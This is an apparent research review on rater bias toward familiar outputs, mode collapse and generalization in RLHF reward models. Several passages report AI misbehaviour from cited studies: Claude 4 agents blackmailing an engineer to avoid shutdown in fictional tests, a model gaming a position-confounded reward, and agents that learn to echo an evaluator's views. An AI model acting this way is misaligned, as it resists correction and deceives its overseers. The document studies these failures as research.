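Move 37 is famous because AlphaGo won. Dharna and colleagues chose their cases for being surprising, so the successes among them are weak evidence of how often experts are wrong when they reject something strange. Experts also criticized AlphaGo's moves after Lee Sedol's Move 78, and they were right. A fair count would require using a stronger program to check every move that commentators disliked at the time.

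Experts can be right about most of the unfamiliar moves they reject and still reject most of the good ones, so it matters which moves a study selects. Suppose experts see 10,000 unfamiliar moves, of which 1 in 100 is good, and reject 90% of the good moves and 99% of the bad ones. They reject 9,891 moves in total, and more than 99% of those rejections are correct, but the other 90 are rejections of good moves, out of only 100 good moves in the set.

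If a strong program proposes the moves instead, and half of them are good, experts with the same habits reject 9,450 moves and are wrong about 4,500 of them, nearly half. They can still tell good moves from bad as well as before, but a suspicion that was appropriate for moves by other people now leads them to reject many more good moves. This is one way to interpret the change in the value of novel Go moves. It also gives developers a reason to tell raters how often a system's strange proposals have worked before, provided that someone has measured this separately for unfamiliar situations, since KataGo's overall record would have been a bad guide to its play around a ring of stones.

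### Tasks without a final score

In these games, the rules decide who won, and players can repeat a disputed strategy many times without harming anyone. Experts who were wrong about overbets lost to Libratus and changed their minds. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because ideas are easier to validate there than at the frontiers of science or medicine. If human ratings were the only score, no later result would correct experts who wrongly rejected a strategy.

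Success is also unusually simple to define in these games. A winning Go move has no side effects to weigh against the win, whereas an unfamiliar business plan might earn money but damage something that nobody measured. Experts' caution may be more useful for judging such plans than it is in Go. Experts can also ask questions about a plan or try it on a small scale, which would give them better information than a professional had in the first minutes after Move 37.

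How well the results from games carry over to other tasks probably depends on how soon a strategy's consequences become visible. Speeding up code or running a repeatable experiment is fairly close to playing a game, since experts can soon check their first impression against a result. It may take years to learn whether a research program or a public policy worked, and even then people may disagree about the cause. For those tasks, the games give good reason to expect that experts will reject some valuable strategies, but they don't show how many, or whether the experts would ever discover their mistake.

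## Whether human ratings of text favor the familiar

Much of the text that people rate to train language models has no final score against which to check their ratings. If the ratings favor familiar answers, raters may seldom see unusual ones, or they may see them and rate them lower.

### What raters compare

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset of 40,476 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA. The prompts come from real conversations between users and chatbots. For each prompt, two of 17 language models each wrote a response, and three to five people rated which was better and by how much. General requests make up 46% of the comparisons, programming 22%, languages other than English 20%, and science and mathematics 12%. Responses average about 1,700 characters, roughly a page. The conversation before them can't exceed 2,000 words, and raters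 judge only the last reply.

The researchers also cleaned the labels in a way that can hide a lone expert's insight. For each pair, they kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those three differed widely. Suppose five programmers compare an ordinary solution with a strange one, and only one of them sees that the strange one is much better. The other four agree that the ordinary one is better, so the dataset records a clear win for it. This rule is probably right for most pairs, since a lone dissenter is often mistaken, but it works against a discovery that few people recognize.

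The two responses can express the same idea even when they come from different models. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 language models on the same everyday prompts. People varied widely in whether they preferred responses with traditional or secular values, and responses that emphasized security or self-expression. The models' English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four candidate answers in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer.

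Models trained on such candidates barely moved toward traditional values, even when the labels always favored those values, because the candidates differed so little. To fix this, the researchers prompted one model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values, and 60% of these sets contained a traditional answer. Models learned the preferences much better from these candidates than from candidates sampled separately from 21 models. This is an easy case, though, because the model could already produce the missing answers when prompted.

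Public preference data are especially scarce for long agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) describes training data for one such model that include 30,395 demonstrations but only 1,150 comparisons. Each comparison is between two possible next steps, which average about 70 tokens and follow a history of about 3,300. A label on such a pair can show which step looks better, but not whether a strange plan would have worked 40 steps later.

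Tests of reward models have a similar gap. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, point out that most of these tests use short, single responses. They built a test from full records of agents' work, some 64 turns long. Both reward models and language-model judges did much worse on the long records. Companies may have private data that cover such work better.

### Typicality bias

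Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also mark down unusual text when they do see it. They call this typicality bias. It would fit well with findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have met before, and that text which is easy to process seems truer and better. Leaving out a noise term, their formula for the reward behind raters' choices is

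r(a) = q(a) + α × log p(a)

Here q(a) is the true quality of response a, and p(a) is its probability under a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not on human feedback. This probability is a proxy for how typical the response is. The weight α measures the bias and is zero if raters don't care about familiarity.

To estimate α, they needed pairs of responses of equal quality. They used HelpSteer, an older dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness, and found 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They computed the average log probability per token of each response under two large base models, then used the Bradley–Terry formula to test whether the more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

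The ratings did favor more typical responses. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had about a 59% chance of being chosen instead of 50%. This bias is mild enough that a less typical response can overcome it by being somewhat better. In the formula, the less typical response has an even chance if unbiased raters would have chosen it 59% of the time.

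The true bias may be smaller, because correctness is only part of quality. A correct response can still be rambling or badly organized, and a base model may well assign such text a lower probability too. Some of the measured α could therefore reflect a fair preference for better writing. Zhang and colleagues separately tested five smaller base models on four datasets, one of which was labeled by GPT-4 rather than people. The models gave the preferred response the higher probability 52% to 62% of the time. That test didn't hold correctness fixed, so the result could equally arise because good answers tend to be typical.

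### How a mild bias can narrow a model

Mode collapse is the tendency of a trained model to keep giving the same few answers when many others would be just as good. Typicality bias could cause it because RLHF amplifies small differences in reward. As explained earlier, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength γ multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/γ). If the base model is the reference, putting the biased reward into this rule gives

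new probability ∝ p(a)^(1 + α/γ) × e^(q(a)/γ)

An exponent above 1 makes likely answers likelier and rare ones rarer. Suppose a question has three equally good one-token answers and γ is 0.1:

| Answer | Base model | After RLHF, α = 0 | After RLHF, α = 0.1 | After RLHF, α = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 65.8% | 96.6% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 23.7% | 3.2% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 10.5% | 0.2% |

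*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from the average log probability per token, but the exponent in the formula applies to the total log probability, so longer responses need a different calculation. For a 300-token response, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of only 0.0019 on the total, and the exponent falls from 6.7 to about 1.02.

The bias can still determine most of what the policy writes, because the policy depends on how raters choose between kinds of response. Suppose half of the base model's stories follow a typical pattern and half an unusual one, the two kinds are equally good, and raters choose the typical kind 59% of the time. The best policy's odds of writing a typical story are the raters' odds of choosing one, raised to the power 1/γ. It therefore writes typical stories 59% of the time when γ is 1, 97% when γ is 0.1, and 99.9% when γ is 0.05. Real training may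 stop well short of this best policy, so these figures show the direction of the effect more than its size.

As with other mistakes that raters share, more labels from the same people would not remove this bias. Developers could estimate the raters' 59% preference to within about 10 points with 100 comparisons, and to within about 1 point with 10,000, but the estimate would settle at 59%, not 50%. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) likewise note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that effects of this kind persist as preference data grow. Developers would have to change the raters or their instructions, or correct the reward. They could subtract an estimate of the bias from the reward, as researchers have tried to do for length and style, but they would first need to know how much of α is a fair judgment of quality.

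Zhang and colleagues propose changing the prompt rather than the rating process. They ask a trained model for five responses, each with a probability, instead of one. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. Unusual answers had evidently become rare in the model but had not disappeared. Developers could therefore use such prompts to show raters a wider range of responses, though raters might still score the unusual ones lower.

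### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models give much the same answers to open-ended requests. They collected 26,000 such requests from real users, chose 100, and had each model answer each one 50 times. They used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how closely pairs of lists matched, with 1 for a perfect match. A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two Qwen models wrote the same one word for word.

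These numbers are hard to interpret without a good comparison. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that two answers to the same request typically have a similarity of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests score only about 0.1, so comparing against them exaggerates the effect. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so a real but smaller effect remains.

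Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. This may not be a sign of collapse, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity and might often do so today. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but didn't use them, because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

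Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each of 750 responses and compare each of 500 pairs, far more ratings per item than most datasets have. People often disagreed, and where they disagreed more, reward models and language-model judges followed the average human rating less closely. The same happened where responses were about equally good. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since there is little difference to predict when responses are truly close in quality. But the researchers are reasonably concerned that if people rate several answers equally on average and a reward model scores one of them higher, training will favor that one for no good reason.

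### How much of the narrowing comes from raters

If raters' taste were the main cause of mode collapse, models should lose most of their diversity when they learn from comparisons. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested this on Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a version from each stage of training. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

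| Version | Imitating example answers | Learning from comparisons | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

In both versions that went through all three stages, imitation caused the largest loss of diversity, before the models had learned from any comparisons. The Think version imitated only two other models. Instruct started from the already narrowed Think model but trained on examples from more sources, and it regained some of the lost diversity. Human preferences may still have contributed indirectly, because the models that wrote the examples had probably learned from preference data themselves.

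Some narrowing is an improvement, because a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 38% of the loss of variety remained on a programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions.

Fine-tuning on human examples can make a model's answers more or less diverse. Skobelev and colleagues measured how alike two answers from a model are, compared with two answers from people. A ratio of 1 means the model varies as much as people do, and a higher ratio means it repeats itself more. On survey questions, three of four small models started with ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the four started between 0.74 and 1.64. After training on enough human answers, the ratios moved toward 1 from both directions. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't inevitably cause mode collapse, but a model that matches the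 variety of human answers still has no examples of strategies that people have never tried.

### Whether model judges prefer predictable stories

Language models now do much of the judging of text, and they might learn in training to favor the familiar and pass that preference on. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models from their base versions through later training. Each version wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. Training made the stories more predictable. Measured with the other family's base model, surprise per token fell by 7% to 9% in one family's stories and by 24% to 25% in the other's.

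Training on preferences hardly changed how much the judges favored predictable stories. When asked which of two stories was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one was even one percentage point higher than its base version's. An increase of more than about 5 points is unlikely even for the pairs that differed most in predictability. This is limited evidence, from small models and ten story prompts, against the simple account that training on preferences makes every judge favor the familiar more. One base model already leaned slightly toward predictable stories, so a judge may have some of this preference before any such training.

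Asking a judge to reward creativity instead could make the judgments worse. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which story was more creative, the trained judges could no longer reliably tell a story from the same words in random order. One judge chose the scrambled words 87% of the time.

The researchers then tried to isolate the judges' taste by producing pairs of stories that were equally good but differed in predictability. They made sampling more random, and they picked the least predictable of the ordinary stories. Both methods yielded some stories that contradicted themselves. When the two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, they preferred the more predictable one in six. Eight pairs are too few to prove much, but they support the earlier doubt about α, because a reader who prefers the more predictable text may just be choosing the one that makes sense.

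### Unusual words and unusual strategies

People's taste in stories is weak evidence about how they judge new strategies. Raters may be able to test a strategy, whereas a story has no result that could prove its readers wrong. Passing over a good strategy can also matter more, because it may be much better than the alternatives, while a reader who passes over one good story can enjoy another.

The measure of typicality also captures wording much better than ideas. Suppose a model describes a plan in 300 ordinary tokens, and the plan's one strange choice appears in a single token with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the figure Google gave for Move 37. The average log probability per token is then lower by 9.2 / 300, or about 0.03, than for a plan whose choice at that point is almost certain. With α at 0.57, the chance that a rater picks the strange plan over an equally good familiar one falls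 from 50% to about 49.6%. Raters may well object much more strongly than that to a strange plan, as poker professionals did to overbets, but α would hardly measure this objection because it would be to the idea.

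## Whether lessons from familiar behavior carry over to unfamiliar behavior

Raters may score some good strategies too low and never see others, but this matters much less if a model can learn the right general rule from the cases they judge well. Someone who has learned to add can add two numbers they have never seen together. Similarly, a reward model that had learned what people want could give the right score to a strategy that nobody had labeled. The coverage bound gives no guarantee about such a strategy, but it describes the worst case, and real models may do much better.

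Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the most extreme form of the hope that lessons carry over, in which a model learns human values from a small amount of ordinary human feedback. Leike was skeptical but thought researchers should run the experiment. The best argument that it could work comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. A large language model learns a great deal from text before anyone gives it feedback. If it can write complicated code, it probably also has some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. Human labels then only have to bring out that existing representation, and a modest number of imperfect labels might be enough.

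### Why labels always fit more than one rule

If a rule fits every label collected so far, reversing its answer on one unlabeled case produces a different rule that fits those labels just as well. With 20 unlabeled cases, each with a yes or no answer, 2^20 rules, or about a million, fit the existing labels.

Nearly all of these rules are arbitrary, and training is unlikely to produce them. A rival that is about as natural as the intended rule is more worrying. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe a model that learns to recognize correct code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model could learn either to classify code by whether it is correct or to predict the label the engineer would give. The last row of this table extends their example to a good method that looks wrong.

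| Code | Is it correct? | Would the engineer call it correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled code that works | Yes | Yes |
| Labeled code with a bug the engineer can find | No | No |
| New code with a bug too subtle for the engineer | No | Yes |
| New code that works by a method the engineer distrusts | Yes | No |

More labels on code the engineer understands cannot distinguish between the two rules. The engineer would mislabel the new code, so labels on it would favor the wrong rule.

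*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a simpler case. The correct answer to every training question was in position A, so a language model could earn its reward either by answering correctly or by always choosing A. The model learned to choose answers by their position.

Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce an agent that reports what the evaluator would say instead of what the agent itself believes. They assume that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, and that the training method is indifferent between agents that perform perfectly in training. An agent that reports its own beliefs and one that imitates the evaluator both earn full reward in every training situation, so a method that looks only at behavior and reward could return either. If the evaluator also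 makes predictable mistakes during training, only an agent that reproduces those mistakes earns full reward, so every agent that performs perfectly imitates the evaluator.

The theorem shows that the wrong rule is possible, not that it is likely. In practice, neural networks learn some rules much more readily than others, so whether the hope is reasonable depends on which rules training favors.

### Which rule training favors

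Brown and Young studied this with agents in small mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, then trained most of them on a second object. An agent trained on red crosses can earn full reward by heading for anything red, for any cross, or only for red crosses. To find out which rule the agents had learned, the researchers put them in mazes with two objects and recorded which one they reached first. The tests covered 276 pairs of objects and included a color and two shapes that never appeared in training.

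The agents chose between objects quite consistently. Brown and Young gave each object a single score, much like a chess rating, and the scores predicted which object an agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting. Shape usually mattered more than color. Goals from early training also persisted, so an agent that had moved on to a second object still favored features of the first. Reversing the order of training could change the result considerably. A simple mathematical model predicted much of this behavior from the training history alone.

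So the rule an agent learns is not arbitrary, and developers may be able to predict it. But nothing ensures that it is the rule they intended. For example, a developer might want an agent that collects red things and get one that prefers crosses.

Those agents learned from scratch, whereas a language model is pretrained on a large share of what people have written. Pretraining could make the model favor the intended rule before it receives any human feedback. Suppose a learner weighs rules by Bayes' theorem and starts by giving "say whether the code is correct" 100 times the weight of "predict the engineer." Labels on which the two rules agree don't change that ratio, however many there are, so the learner continues to favor the intended rule.

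A few mistaken labels could reverse this. Suppose the learner assumes that each label has a 5% chance of departing from the true rule. A label that records one of the engineer's predictable mistakes then has a probability of 5% under the intended rule and 95% under its rival, which shifts the ratio toward the rival by a factor of 19. Two such labels shift it by a factor of 361, putting the rival ahead by almost 4 to 1. Pretraining may not favor the intended rule much either, because human text teaches a model both what correct code looks like and what people tend to say about code.

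### Strong models trained by weak ones

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, looked for evidence in 2023 by letting a small language model play the part of the human rater. They trained it on correct labels for a task, then had it label new examples, mistakes included. A much larger model trained on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. Their measure, the performance gap recovered, is

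(student's accuracy − weak supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the student would have scored 90% had it been trained on correct labels, then the student has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

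The students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. An extra training term that reinforced the student's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. In chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the supervisor was only a little weaker, and almost nothing when it was very weak. On the task closest to RLHF, predicting which chatbot response people prefer, they usually recovered about 10%, and the extra training term did not fix this.

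The researchers found signs of both rules. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students, which supports the hope that a capable model will learn the intended rule. But when the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, because the student began to learn the supervisor's errors.

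Burns and colleagues give two reasons their experiment was probably too easy. A future model may easily imitate human errors because it will know a great deal about people, whereas GPT-4 may not have had a ready-made representation of a smaller model's errors. GPT-4 had also read human answers to many similar problems, so it already had knowledge that training could bring out, but nobody has written down how to judge a strategy that no person has thought of.

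In 2024 Leike took the poor results on preferences as some evidence that RLHF will not scale to models that outperform their raters, but stressed that people differ from small models. Researchers have since tried to get more from weak supervisors. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), weak models criticized the strong model's work instead of labeling it, and the strong model improved on tests of reasoning and alignment. This brings the approach closer to debate, but with the roles of judge and critic swapped.

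### Reward models tested on other preference data

The student models in the 2023 experiments faced test questions of the same kind as their training questions. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (May 2026), Le, Cao and colleagues made the test harder by training reward models on one set of preferences and testing them on others. They used three datasets about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). A model with 1 to 2 billion parameters learned from the labels on half of a dataset's training examples, then labeled the other half for a student model with 8 billion parameters.

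The table shows how often reward models built on Llama, Meta's open-weight family, picked the preferred response. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test data | Trained on weak labels from HelpSteer3 | Trained on correct labels from HelpSteer3 | Trained on correct labels from the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 75.7% | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 68.7% | 73.5% | 77.3% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 54.4% | 61.0% | 72.6% |

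A developer who tested the student only on HelpSteer3 would have thought it was nearly as good as a model trained on correct labels. But on Anthropic Helpful, the student did little better than guessing and scored 18 points below a model trained for that dataset. Training on correct HelpSteer3 labels still left a gap of nearly 12 points.

The pattern is weaker but still holds in the averages over all six datasets and two model families. Students trained on weak labels fell 1.0 point short of the comparison model on their own dataset and 6.4 points short on the others. Of those 6.4 points, 5.2 came from changing datasets and only 1.2 from the weak labels. Better labels on familiar cases would therefore have recovered less than a fifth of the loss.

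Le and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning was overwriting useful knowledge from pretraining, so they added a penalty that kept the student's internal representation of each response close to the pretrained model's. On average, this reduced the shortfall on other datasets from 6.4 points to 5.5. The Llama student in the table improved from 54% to 61% accuracy on Anthropic Helpful, but a Qwen student with the same training and test data fell from 59% to 57%, slightly worse than its weak supervisor. Pretraining seems to provide some general knowledge of what people prefer, but preserving that knowledge does not reliably solve the problem.

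The drop probably exaggerates how badly the models generalize, because the datasets reflect different standards for a good answer. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. People supplied the preferences in those two, while GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's. A reward model that had learned one group's standards perfectly would still score lower by another's. The prompts, writing styles and raters all changed at once, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the causes. All the responses were ordinary chatbot text. If reward models do this much worse when moved from one set of such responses to another, they may well do even worse on a strategy unlike any of them, but the experiment did not test that.

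### Teaching reasons as well as examples

If examples fit several rules, developers can try to teach the intended rule by explaining it. For example, "the engineer rejected this code because it deletes files the user still needs" fits far fewer rules than "the engineer rejected this code." The best evidence for this approach comes from *Teaching Claude Why*, by Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026).

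Kutasov and colleagues wanted to correct a failure in Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down when working as agents in fictional tests. Most of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, without the tools an agent uses. The researchers think that when training covers a situation poorly, a model falls back on expectations from its pretraining text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. In a related test, about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved more often when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude. Relying on pretraining to supply the intended rule is therefore risky, since here it seems to have supplied a bad one.

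The researchers further trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of written examples. They then measured how often it took the harmful option in three tests, which offered chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training examples | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI faces a similar temptation and resists it | 30 million | 15% |
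| The AI resists and discusses its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| A user faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action in nearly the same situation barely helped, but adding reasons helped a great deal. The advice examples looked very unlike the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to talk about it. Training on them still changed what the AI did when it faced a dilemma itself. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a broader automated check for misbehavior. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on examples resembling the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in less similar situations more often than later models did.

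Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one set of experiments, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

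It is less certain that the reasons themselves caused the improvement. To produce the advice, a model wrote a draft and then rewrote it to fit the constitution more closely. Training on the unrewritten drafts, which were also advice about ethical dilemmas, resulted in a harmful choice rate of 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The quality of the reasoning mattered at least as much as its presence, so developers need a person or model that can already reason well about the subject.

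Principles are easier to apply to blackmail than to a new strategy. The tests put the model in situations its extra training had not covered, but people already knew the right choice and had written about such choices for centuries. For an unfamiliar research plan or a new way to run a power grid, the principle "don't cause harm" may be clear while nobody knows whether the plan causes harm. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. They do not believe their methods would reduce the risk that a model learns reward hacking in training environments that encourage it.

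Developers are nonetheless relying more on models to carry lessons over to unfamiliar situations. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, with firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

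### Training that makes other cases worse

Training on some cases can also make a model worse on others, even when it is capable of doing well on both. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (July 2026) deliberately built language models that fail this way.

Their simplest model learned to play two characters, Alice and Bob, who answer multiple-choice science questions. Each question began with a label, either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, and Bob did the opposite. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on 1,500 examples of the two characters until it played each about half the time. They then trained it with reinforcement learning only on questions with label A, rewarding correct answers.

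Accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%, and under label B it fell from 40% to zero. The questions under the two labels were identical, and the original Gemma model answered about 65% of them correctly, so the model had not lost the knowledge. Reinforcement learning had taught it to act as Alice. When the researchers trained on label B instead, it acted as Bob and refused under label A. They saw the same drop to zero with three other models, one of them with 27 billion parameters, and with two different sets of questions in place of the labels.

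A version with 20 characters and six labels gave a similar result. Each character answered under three labels and refused under the other three. Training on labels A, D and F selected the one character who answered under all three. Accuracy rose to about 60% under those labels and fell to zero under B, C and E.

The version most relevant to continued relabeling used years as labels. Three characters answered questions marked up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively, and refused later ones. Training on questions marked 2025 made the model answer them, and further training on 2026 did the same for that year, but the model never answered a question marked 2027. Developers who kept training on the latest cases would have seen each problem disappear, but the model would have been no closer to handling the next one.

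Barzdukas and colleagues describe their models as artificial and offer them as proof that such failures can happen, not as an estimate of how often they do. The failure was more or less guaranteed in advance, because the researchers included no character who answered under every label. Suppose they had added Carol, who answers under both A and B. Training on label A would reward Alice and Carol equally. In the researchers' simplified mathematical model, if w is each character's share of the mixture, then

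growth rate of ln(w_Carol / w_Alice) = (w_Carol − w_Alice) × (their reward − average reward)

Whichever character starts with the larger share therefore increases its lead. Training on A improves the answers under B if Carol starts ahead, and makes them worse if Alice does. The hope that lessons carry over thus depends on pretraining producing more of Carol than of Alice. That is likely for science questions, where a label shouldn't matter. The experiment cannot show whether it is likely for unfamiliar strategies, because the researchers chose the characters themselves and changed only the label in front of a familiar question.

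### What a decisive test would need

A model can face new prompts while its possible responses stay familiar, or use a new strategy on a familiar prompt. Tang and colleagues separate the two by showing that the coverage coefficient is at most

(mismatch in prompts) × (mismatch in responses)

The experiments in this section varied questions, datasets, situations, objects and labels. Brown and Young's agents encountered colors and shapes they had never seen, but walking to an object was not a new behavior. None of these tests required a model to judge a strategy that was new to both people and the model.

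A decisive test would need strategies that appear neither in the labels nor in the pretraining text. This rules out famous examples such as Move 37, which any recent language model's pretraining text describes. Researchers could invent a game after the model's pretraining cutoff, label ordinary play, and have a separate program discover strong strategies by playing against itself. They would also need to measure each strategy's true value over many games and withhold it from the model during training.

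The test should include both discoveries and exploits, chosen so that raters often get them wrong. Suppose it has 100 good strategies and 100 bugs in the game's software that win without real play. Raters approve 20 of the good strategies and 80 of the exploits. The possible rules then give very different scores:

| What the reward model learned | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| The intended rule | 200 of 200 |
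| Reject anything unfamiliar | 100 of 200 |
| Predict the raters | 40 of 200 |

All three rules could score almost the same on an ordinary test set, where raters are nearly always right. The strategies would also have to be truly different from one another, because 100 examples of one opening show only how the model judges that opening.

Finally, researchers would have to train a policy against the reward model and see how the policy behaves. Burns and colleagues did not do this. Le and colleagues went a little further by using some of their reward models to choose the best of four responses, but they did not train a policy either. A reward model can score 200 chosen strategies well and still overrate one that nobody thought to include. The experiments on over-optimization showed that a policy readily finds such errors during training.
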